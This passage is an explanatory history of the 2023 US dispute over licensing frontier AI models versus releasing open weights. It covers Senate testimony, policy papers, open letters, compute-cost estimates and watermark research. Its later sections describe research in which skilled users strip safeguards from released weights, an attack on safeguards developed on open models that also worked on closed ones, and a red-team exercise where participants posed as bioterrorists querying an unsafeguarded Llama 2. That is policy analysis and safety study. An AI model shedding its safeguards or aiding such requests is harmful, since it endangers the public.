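# The 2023 dispute between open-source advocates and proponents of licensing frontier AI models

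## The licensing proposals of 2023 and the statement for openness

In 2023 politicians, AI companies and researchers in the United States argued over whether developers should need the government's permission to build or release the most capable AI models. In May Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, asked the Senate to consider such a requirement. In July a group of 24 authors examined how such a requirement might work, and in September two senators included one in an outline for legislation. Opponents included the Firefox maker Mozilla, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and others who publish AI models or build on published ones. They expected such controls to concentrate power in a few companies and make AI less safe.

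### Weights, and two meanings of "license"

A language model is a large statistical program that predicts a likely response to whatever a user types. During training, computers adjust a very large set of numbers inside the program, called weights, to improve its predictions. Time magazine, covering the dispute in August 2023, called the weights "the complete mathematical description of the model". Anyone who has them can run the model, train it further and change how it behaves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of training the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars. Running a trained model cost far less, though it usually still required data-center hardware.

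An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer posts for anyone to download, whether or not it also releases the training data and code. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access to the model, the model is closed. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with its partner Microsoft, and that customers used them through an API, an interface between their own software and OpenAI's servers. He said this arrangement let OpenAI watch for misuse and act against it, and protected the company's intellectual property. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control. In 2023 many people called open-weight models "open source", and Anderljung and colleagues applied that term to any model freely available online, even one with restrictions on its use.

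Such terms are a license in the copyright sense, a contract between the developer and the user. Meta's terms for its Llama 2 model, for instance, ruled out some large-scale commercial use. Altman and the senators meant permission from a government, which can refuse or revoke it, as it can with a bank or a nuclear plant. The two kinds of license are separate, so a developer might need the government's permission even for a model released under the most permissive software license.

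### From the LLaMA leak to the Senate hearing

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA. The company took a middle course between open and closed release, offering the weights to researchers, who had to apply case by case. Within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, and anyone could download them over the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

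Altman appeared on May 16 before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Altman suggested in his opening remarks that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. His written testimony was slightly softer, referring to "licensing or registration requirements". Registration can be weaker than licensing because it may only require a developer to tell the government what it is doing, without letting it refuse permission.

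Altman went further when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". He asked for a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also wanted independent audits and specific safety tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the far more powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across all kinds of tasks, and not for "what these models are capable of today". He also said it should not stop startups, independent researchers or the open-source community.

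Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide which models needed a license was by the amount of computation that went into them, with a threshold that could move as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of capabilities, and offhand suggested two, manipulating a person's behavior or beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. He did not say what should happen when an open model crossed the threshold, which was the central question in the dispute for the rest of the year.

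Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, proposed a safety review modeled on that of the Food and Drug Administration. A developer would have to show why the benefits outweighed the harms "in order to get that license". The requirement would apply to models deployed at large scale, to something like a hundred million users, so even a model of modest ability could need a license if it became popular enough. He also wanted an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether the country needed a new agency, she answered, "I don't think so." Asked whether a company should need a license to produce one of these tools, she said, "Some of them potentially, yes." Later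 in the hearing, she agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialized agency.

Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". The companies were asking for regulation, but only OpenAI was asking for licenses. Hawley doubted the whole approach. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Four months later he endorsed an outline that included both an agency and a right to sue.

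### The senators' letter and Meta's answer

On June 6 Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023). The senators acknowledged that open access lets a larger community find and fix flaws, and that centralizing AI expertise could entrench the big technology firms. They also noted that criminals had misused ChatGPT, a closed product. Their complaint was that LLaMA, once public, would "always be available to bad actors", whereas the developer of a closed model can respond to abuse by updating it.

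In the senators' example, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender poses as somebody's son and begs for money, while LLaMA wrote it. Because this compares a finished consumer product with a research model, it is better evidence that LLaMA lacked safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, than evidence about openness itself. The senators asked Meta what risk assessment it had made, how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead, but they did not mention licensing.

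Meta in effect answered in July by releasing Llama 2 for anyone to download. It argued that outside developers would stress-test the model and solve problems quickly. By late August it had added Code Llama, a family of models for programming. Time reported that the largest of them nearly matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, on coding benchmarks.

### The design in "Frontier AI Regulation"

The most detailed account of how licensing could work, *Frontier AI Regulation*, also appeared in July. It had 24 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, and cautioned that being listed as an author did not mean agreeing with every claim. The paper defined frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. One example was a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological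 weapon. The definition says "could" because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. The paper did not judge any model then in use to be that dangerous, but it advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be. Part of its reasoning was proliferation, the spread of a model's capabilities to others through release, theft or imitation.

Anderljung and colleagues began their proposal with safety standards. Developers would try out practices with academics and civil society groups, the practices that worked would become standards, and some standards would eventually become law. Much of the groundwork was missing, since nobody yet had a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

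The paper next discussed what it called visibility. Regulators need information about AI models to govern them, so governments might audit models, protect whistleblowers, and invite or compel companies to report on their models. The paper suggested that governments could consider starting on standards and reporting right away.

Enforcement was the contentious part. The mildest option was voluntary certification, which the paper said would probably be too weak for frontier models. A stronger one was a supervisory authority with the power to fine companies, name them publicly and, in bad cases, shut them out of the market. Such an authority mostly punishes a company after it has broken a rule, whereas a license requires the company to satisfy the regulator before it may act.

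"Frontier AI Regulation" distinguished a license to deploy a model from a license to develop one. To deploy a frontier model widely, a company would have to show that it met the safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. The draft standards called for testing the model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably people could control it, and for outside experts to examine it. The results would determine the terms of release, from no added restrictions to no release at all. In the worst case, the developer should consider deleting the model. After release, the company would keep checking for new dangers.

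The proposed duty to be able to withdraw a model at short notice conflicts with releasing open weights, because a developer cannot withdraw weights that others have already copied. The paper suggested preserving this ability "for example by not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe". It said that open-sourcing AI models "can be an important public good" and did not object to it for smaller or less capable models. But a deployment license on these terms would probably have ruled out open release for any frontier model whose safety remained in doubt.

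A development license would apply earlier than a deployment license, before or during training. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed it as a complement because a model can be stolen before its release, and because companies often use models internally or try them on small groups first, which makes it unclear when deployment begins. To get this license, a developer might have to protect its weights against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a new training run. The paper acknowledged that approval at the development stage is less common in other industries, but it cited precedents in the United States, which requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft and makes most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens register and submit to inspections. It suggested subsidies to help small organizations bear the cost.

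Which models would need a license? The authors had no firm recommendation. One option was to count training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. They suggested 10^26 FLOP as an example, a figure that perhaps exceeded the training of any model up to then and that would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone. They also floated the same number as a safe harbor, with a blanket exemption for everything below it. A compute threshold is simple, and a developer knows before training which side of it a model will fall on. Its weakness is that algorithms improve, so the same compute buys a more capable model each year. The authors' remedy was to let the threshold fall over time by a formula. (Blumenthal and Hawley used 10^26 in a bill of September 2025, as Nextgov's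 *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported.)

The paper's appendix also suggests "minimal requirements" on open-sourcing models trained with ten or a hundred times less compute than the threshold, because someone could download a model from just below the threshold and train it further until it passed. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, these requirements would begin at 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $10 million or $1 million at the paper's prices. This matters more to open developers than the main threshold does, because many more organizations can afford that much compute.

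The paper argued that licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. It cautioned that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The risks it listed for the scheme included centralization of power and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

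Markus Anderljung, a lead author and head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote in an online comment that he thought a licensing regime was probably necessary. According to Time, he said the group had made its recommendations less definitive so that they could represent multiple authors.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was not on the author list, although its chief executive had signed a statement in May that ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An anonymous source at the company told Time that people there agreed it was too early to discuss licensing, and that Anthropic stayed out because the paper concentrated on licensing over other measures, such as making developers liable for damage. This account comes from a single source, but it is consistent with the public view of Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, that licensing would be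 "bad policy". The paper nonetheless thanks Clark for feedback. Concern about extreme risks therefore did not always lead to support for licensing, even among the leading laboratories.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. It was an outline for a law, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. In the text published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, the senators called for an independent oversight body to run a licensing regime. Companies would have to register if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would need programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident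 reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules, a precaution against the capture that Hawley had complained of in May. The framework also included Hawley's preferred remedy, a right for people to sue AI companies over harms.

The senators proposed to cover more models than Altman or Anderljung and colleagues had. They named GPT-4, which was already on the market, as an example of a model that should be regulated, whereas Altman had excluded the capabilities of existing models and Anderljung and colleagues had warned against burdening such models. The senators gave no compute threshold. They did not mention open weights either, though they wanted export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. It is hard to see how a developer could respect such a limit while offering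 the same model for download worldwide, but the outline did not address this question.

### The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness

The best-known reply from the open side came seven weeks later in the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter of a few paragraphs coordinated by Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. Two Mozilla publications together date the letter to October 30 or 31, 2023. *Charging ahead on AI openness and safety* (2024) places it in October, before the UK's AI Safety Summit, and in *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Mark Surman of Mozilla and a co-author wrote on November 7 that they had signed it "last week". The summit opened on November 1 at Bletchley Park, where heads of government met companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French open-weight developer Mistral, according to the UK government's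 *Safety Testing* (2023). The letter's timing was pointed, although the signatories named neither the summit nor any bill.

The statement for openness began by conceding that openly available models "come with risks and vulnerabilities" and that malicious people can abuse them. It claimed that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It said this had been seen "time and time again", but gave no examples. It also rejected the idea that "tight and proprietary control" of foundational models is the only path to protection from society-scale harm, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It added that a rush into "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition, but did not specify which kind it meant.

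The letter rejected the view that closed control was the only way to safety. Anderljung and colleagues had not made that claim, and they could have accepted much of the letter. The signatories asked for investment in a range of approaches with three aims: to speed up the understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms through independent research; to increase public scrutiny by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems; and to lower barriers for new companies that set out to build AI responsibly. The second aim is compatible with the July paper's chapter on visibility. A license is most likely to interfere with the third.

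The signatories did not mention licensing or say what "open" means, beyond noting a "dynamic discourse" about it. They acknowledged that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI. People who wanted every model published on the day it was finished could sign the statement alongside people who wanted a cautious release in stages.

The statement was broad enough to attract signatories with different interests and views. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face and Anjney Midha of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all worked for companies with a commercial stake in open models. Other signatories were better known as critics of the technology industry, including Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.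 The digital ministers of France and Taiwan and the security expert Bruce Schneier also signed. Surman and his co-author counted more than 1,500 other signatories on November 7, and the total later reached 1,821. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, published the following year, again described the signatories as people with different perspectives on open-source AI.

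Mozilla objected to licensing separately from the Joint Statement, in a post of November 7. Surman and his co-author complained there of "nods" at the summit towards licensing large language models. They quoted the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had written that licensing would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks". Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had made a similar argument about concentration after Altman's testimony. Narayanan had also signed the Joint Statement, but nobody had asked the other signatories to endorse his view of licensing.

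## Arguments about market power and enforcement

Opponents of licensing expected it to entrench the leading companies and doubted that any government could enforce it. Nobody had tried such a scheme on AI, so both sides relied on reasoning and precedent.

### Delangue's objection and regulatory capture

Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face depends on other people's freedom to publish models, objected to licensing on Twitter within days of Altman's testimony. He compared a license for training models to a license for writing code. He thought the requirement would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few" and drastically slow down "progress, fairness & transparency", as The Verge reported in May 2023. A month later he told a House hearing that openness lets civil society, academics and policymakers "counterbalance the power of big private companies", according to VentureBeat's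 *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned with American interests*.

The comparison with writing code applies to a license on all training, but Altman had asked for one only above a threshold, which would have exempted almost every programmer. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Delangue's company, told The Verge that she could imagine a "commercial ML developer license" for individuals who train models above some threshold. AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) quoted objections from other executives. Tim Sweeney of Epic Games likened licensing to the government deciding who may write or speak, and Alex Ratner of Snorkel AI called Altman's argument "self-serving".

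Critics who warned of regulatory capture feared two different outcomes. Gary Marcus told senators that rules might achieve nothing except to "keep out the little players". Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, expected a "superficial checkbox exercise" that would let large companies carry on as before without real liability. Both could happen at once, since paperwork that OpenAI can complete easily may take up much of a startup's year.

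Altman's motive is weak evidence either way. Marcus writes in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that Altman returned to the Senate two years later and in effect tried to block AI regulation. That looks like self-interest, but a company that expected a license to protect it would have had reason to keep asking for one.

### Howard's argument about access to the full model

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, developed the worry about concentration into a full argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). The essay started from a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which two of its authors had shared with him in advance drafts. Howard argued that if AI stops short of overwhelming power, licensing would be unnecessary and might bring some regulatory capture, but "we can live with it". He objected to licensing in the case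 it was meant for, where AI does become overwhelmingly powerful.

He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm, because the harm depends on what the user does with it. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee therefore cannot allow the model itself to be released to the public, and can only let the developer sell a restricted service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The developer's staff still have the full model, and can retrain it for new tasks, study its inner workings, change its weights and use it to build the next model faster than anyone outside. If AI becomes as powerful as the proposals assume, this access gives the developer power over everyone else, including the governments meant to supervise it.

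Howard estimated that training GPT-4 cost perhaps $100 million, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. He argued that others left without access would get the weights by bribery, blackmail or hacking, so the rule would mainly keep the full model from people who are neither rich nor willing to break the law. He thought that gaps in power this large had historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

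Howard argued that licensing would disadvantage open developers even if their models were identical to closed ones. If two organizations trained the same model on the same data in the same way, one could offer it as a service and get a license. The other, if it published the weights, would be refused however careful it had been. Howard wrote that it could "never provide the same safety guarantees", because anybody can retrain the published copy for any purpose.

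Howard overstated how strict the proposal was. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a risk assessment to decide the terms of release, rather than a guarantee of harmlessness, and they expected release with safeguards to suit many models. A developer could still have published a model that the assessment found safe enough. But only closed developers can maintain safeguards after release, so requiring them would in practice often have prevented open developers from releasing models that were acceptable only with safeguards.

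### What the high threshold and the subsidies leave standing

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated the complaint about incumbents. They conceded that regulation can increase incumbents' power even when the regulator is expert, and wrote that those designing it should actively combat this. Their threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered only training runs that cost around $100 million or more, and they suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations comply. A company that can pay for such a run can presumably also pay for a risk assessment, which answers most of the objection about compliance costs as long as the threshold stays that high.

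Proponents of licensing listed fairly ordinary precautions against regulatory capture: involving a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, using independent experts, reviewing the rules regularly, rotating staff, and requiring former officials to wait before working for the companies they regulated. They also wanted governments to hire people who understand AI, since a regulator who knows less than the industry has to rely on what the industry tells it. These measures make it harder for companies to win over officials, but they don't limit the regulator's own power. Howard feared that a board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

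Howard's point about identical models also holds with a subsidy. The money can pay for tests and paperwork, but it can't enable a developer to recall or monitor weights that strangers have copied.

The threshold protects universities and startups less than it appears to, because it was meant to fall as algorithms improved. If it fell a hundredfold, to 10^24 FLOP, previously exempt universities and startups would need a license for a training run that cost about $1 million at the proposal's estimated prices. How soon that might happen depends on how fast training gets cheaper, which is also the central question about enforcement.

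### Whether open weights disperse power

Delangue and Howard both saw open models as the remedy for concentration. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) argued that openness alone could not remedy it. Its co-author Sarah Myers West had also distrusted licensing in May, so her position fits neither camp.

"Open (For Business): Big Tech, Concentrated Power, and the Political Economy of Open AI", a 2023 paper, examines who controls the resources needed to build and run a large model. Few organizations outside the big technology companies can afford the computing power, and the expense continues after training because serving a model to the public also takes a great deal of it. The paper cites a rough estimate that a single week of running ChatGPT used more computing power than the whole training of the model behind it. Most developers train their models with CUDA, software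 that Nvidia owns and that supports only Nvidia's chips. Meta and Google created the two leading toolkits for building models, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and still pay for them, which makes it easy for both companies to absorb what outsiders build. Even EleutherAI, a nonprofit that published the weights, training details and data of its GPT-Neo model, relied on corporate backers for access to Amazon's computers.

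Widder and colleagues concluded that the fullest openness is necessary for fair competition but far from sufficient. They also observed that some of the most vocal lobbying for open-source exemptions from Europe's AI Act came from the large companies that open models were supposed to challenge.

This seriously weakens the claim that open weights would cure concentration, but it gives less support to the case for licensing. Widder and colleagues accepted that open models let outsiders examine, adapt and build on systems they could never have trained. A license that ruled out open release at the frontier would remove those benefits without changing who controls the chips, data and money.

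Concentration also creates risks that have little to do with prices. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, worried about dependence on a single model. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If many employers use it to screen applicants, a person it misjudges may be rejected by all of them, whereas employers judging independently would not all make the same mistake. The few companies behind such models would also gain influence over which opinions users see and what they can discuss.

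Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that GPT-3.5 already had this position in 2023. The market had produced the dependence without any license, and a very popular open model could produce it too. Licensing would make it worse by reducing the number of alternatives, though how much worse depends on how many companies would have competed at the frontier anyway. (Whether outside scrutiny makes models safer is a separate matter, for which there are experiments.)

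### What Falcon cost

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that malicious people would ignore a licensing requirement and train their models anyway. A government could make data centers report customers who use a lot of computing power. But as training gets cheaper, they argued, the government would have to monitor ever smaller customers in more countries, until the surveillance became draconian.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example was Falcon, one of the most capable open models of the time, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Training it took 384 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) 60 days, or 552,960 GPU-hours. Narayanan and Kapoor put the rental price of an A100 at $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, so the run would have cost between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate of less than $1 million holds only if the price is below about $1.81 an hour, although they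 noted that bulk buyers usually pay less than the hourly rate. These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and data preparation.

However, Falcon is a poor test of the proposal they were criticizing. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so the whole run cannot have used much more than 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. Falcon would therefore not have needed a license. Its price shows that many organizations could afford to train a useful model in 2023, but training a frontier model took perhaps a hundred times as much money, so Falcon is not evidence that anyone could do that secretly.

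### How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The argument therefore depends on how quickly training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that training an image-recognition model to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, the cost halves about every 15 months and falls a hundredfold in about eight and a half years, which is rather longer than the "few years" they thought licensing could gain at most.

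But they presented the figure as a cost, when it measures compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counted the operations needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and treated cheaper hardware separately. At the traditional pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved about 11-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gains gives a fall in cost of about 480-fold, and at that rate a hundredfold fall would take a little over five years. Better algorithms alone weaken a threshold written in FLOP, but the number of people who can afford to evade it depends on what training costs.

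Estimates for language models are much faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then modeled capability *C* as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the return on additional compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. From three families of Llama models they estimated *k* at 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. The weak point is *k*, because each of the three families gives a different value, and the resulting estimates range from no improvement at all to 50-fold a year.

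*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher figure. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt frontier development. The estimate tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, which is close to what an evader would care about. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

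| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 8.5 years |
| Low end of Barnett's range | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, catching up with a known capability | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The later evidence for language models supports "a few years" better than Narayanan and Kapoor's own example did. But small developers may gain less from algorithmic advances than a single yearly rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, a new model architecture and a better balance between model size and data. The benefit of both depends on the scale of training.

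A license would probably not slow the trend much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute was needed to develop 36 innovations used in two leading models. Half of the innovations would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more than eight Nvidia H100 chips.

### Enforcement and the value of a delay

By 2026 Barnett, an advocate of restraint, agreed with much of this. He wrote in *The Closing Window* that if algorithms keep improving unchecked, control through compute will probably become infeasible at some point, for instance once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. The measures he thinks would prevent or postpone this include tracking chips, steering small buyers towards rented computing and, under a future agreement to restrain AI, restricting some research.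 This list tends to support Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier prediction that enforcement would require more and more intrusive measures.

Howard claimed that enforcement was impossible from the start because volunteers could link their gaming computers over the internet and train a model together, though he admitted that organizing this would be difficult. That possibility does not show that enforcement was impossible. Barnett treats training across scattered machines as a growing danger that governments might still counter, for example by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. In 2026 a few factories still made nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sat in relatively few large data centers. A frontier training run may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Running the finished model takes only a few chips, so a government has very little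 to inspect once the weights are public.

A license would have held back each new capability for a limited time. Part of that delay exists without any law. Anderljung and colleagues noted that other developers commonly reproduce a new result within one or two years, even when its inventors keep the model closed. An outside group took about two years to match and publish the equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A license would have lengthened the delay by stopping law-abiding developers from publishing sooner, and it would have done so again for each more dangerous capability as the frontier advanced.

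Anderljung and colleagues defended a delay of two or three years by comparing it to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. As one defense, they wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, which would protect people no matter who had the model.

The comparison with software is only partly apt, because a manufacturer can usually write and distribute a patch, and the researcher can set a deadline, while nobody is responsible for protecting society against a new pathogen. If nobody uses the delay, it only postpones the harm. Howard also wanted to strengthen society's defenses, but expected this to go faster if defenders everywhere had the full models. He acknowledged that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be "a big job". Neither side estimated how long such work would take, so neither could show that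 the delay was long enough or that it was unnecessary.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Howard preferred to regulate what people do with AI, much as Christina Montgomery of IBM had urged the senators. He argued that a model only turns numbers into other numbers and cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. The law already works this way for computers and pen and paper, where the person who misuses the tool is liable and the maker generally is not. He would add safety checks for high-risk applications such as medicine, and a duty to disclose any plan to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Open developers could publish their weights under such rules, and the hospital or bank that used the model would be responsible for complying.

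Before Howard's essay appeared, Anderljung and colleagues had argued that rules for particular sectors reach the wrong people. A hospital will mostly comply, because it is easy to find and has money and a reputation to lose. Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments are much harder to regulate and are the most likely to use a model for mass harm. A dangerous capability may also come to light only after release, when anyone might already have the model.

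Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection, that criminals would ignore the rules, is weaker against licensing because a license binds the developer. Criminals who could never train a frontier model themselves cannot download weights that nobody has published. Licensing works less well against hostile states, which may be able to train their own model or steal one.

Rules on use can apply the same method when the harm requires something besides a model. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs DNA or a laboratory, and a government can require the law-abiding companies that supply them to check their customers. Howard favored such controls, as did Anderljung and colleagues. These controls help less against computer break-ins or automated propaganda, where the attacker may need only the weights and a machine to run them on.

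## Tests of whether open weights help people do harm

Advocates of openness, such as Mozilla and Hugging Face, expected outsiders who can study a model to find its flaws and help fix them. Proponents of restriction, such as Anderljung and colleagues, expected that some people who download a dangerous model would misuse it, and that its developer could not monitor them or take the model back. A single release can have both effects, so the dispute is about which is larger. Experiments so far have measured only parts of each effect.

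### The watermark tested on Meta's OPT

As an example of useful scrutiny, Delangue told the House science committee on June 22, 2023, that University of Maryland researchers had used OPT, a language model that Meta had released, to develop a watermark (*Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, 2023). A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognize machine-written text.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the method. Before the model picks each word, a program randomly assigns part of the vocabulary to a "green" list and makes the green words somewhat more likely. A detector that can reconstruct the lists then counts the green words. If the green list holds a share *γ* of the vocabulary, a human text of *T* words should contain about *γT* green words. The detector measures how far the actual count *g* exceeds that:

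*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

If half the vocabulary is on the green list, a person writing 200 words should use about 100 green ones. A text with 135 has a *z* of nearly 5, which would happen by chance less than once in a million texts. Favoring green words more strongly makes detection easier but can distort the text. The researchers measured this trade-off on OPT because they needed a model whose word probabilities they could change, which is impossible for a customer who sees only a closed model's finished answers.

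The example supports Delangue's claim that open models make safety research possible. It is weaker evidence that scrutiny makes the released models safer, because the researchers invented a new safeguard and did not repair a flaw in OPT. The safeguard also works better for closed models, since a company can watermark every answer its service gives, while people who run open weights on their own computers can leave the watermark out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem, although employees of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, helped write it. The watermark researchers ran their main experiments on a version of OPT with 1.3 billion weights, far too small for any of the proposed licenses to cover. Research of this kind could therefore have continued under licensing, though work that requires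 a frontier model might not have.

Scrutiny of open models can also reveal flaws in closed ones. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes researchers who used open weights to develop an attack on safeguards, and found that it also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their work revealed the weakness to the public as well as to the companies. Delangue himself told the committee that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", and said that Hugging Face restricted access to some of the material on its site.

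### Why fixing a model differs from patching software

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues called the opposing worry the proliferation problem. They thought it worsened two other problems: developers cannot predict everything a model will be able to do, and determined users find ways around safeguards. After an open release, or a leak like LLaMA's, a developer that discovers either problem cannot correct it in copies people have already downloaded.

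Publishing the code of ordinary software can help attackers find flaws, but in practice it has often helped defenders more. Seger and colleagues, many of them from the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubted that this would hold for highly capable AI models. They drew on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who argued that the balance depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and whether it will reach everyone who needs it.

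Software does well by these criteria because attackers often find flaws on their own, a patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. With an AI model, researchers may not understand which part of the system causes a failure, and a fix often makes the failure rarer without eliminating it. Users also don't have to install the fix. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes a capability, so anyone who wants that capability has a reason to keep the old copy.

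Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative and accepted that openness had so far brought large net benefits in most software and AI development. Their argument is mainly about flaws in the model itself. Defenders can also use an open model to protect other things, such as by searching their own software for weaknesses, and Tse and colleagues count this as a benefit of open weights.

A developer's safeguards do not resolve the problem, because people with enough skill can remove them from released weights and share the altered copy. The remaining question is how much harm such a copy would help people do.

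### The hackathon of 2023

In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) published an early test in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Most of them worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. They recruited 17 people, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, and asked them to play a terrorist who wants to obtain a dangerous pathogen. They chose a pathogen that they thought was unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.

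Participants had one to three hours to question two versions of Llama 2 side by side, the ordinary one and one without safeguards, and could also search the web. The organizers told them to make their supposed intentions obvious, so that the ordinary version's refusals would stand in for those of a future model with near-perfect safeguards. Afterwards, the organizers compared the conversations with a private checklist of the information a real attacker would need.

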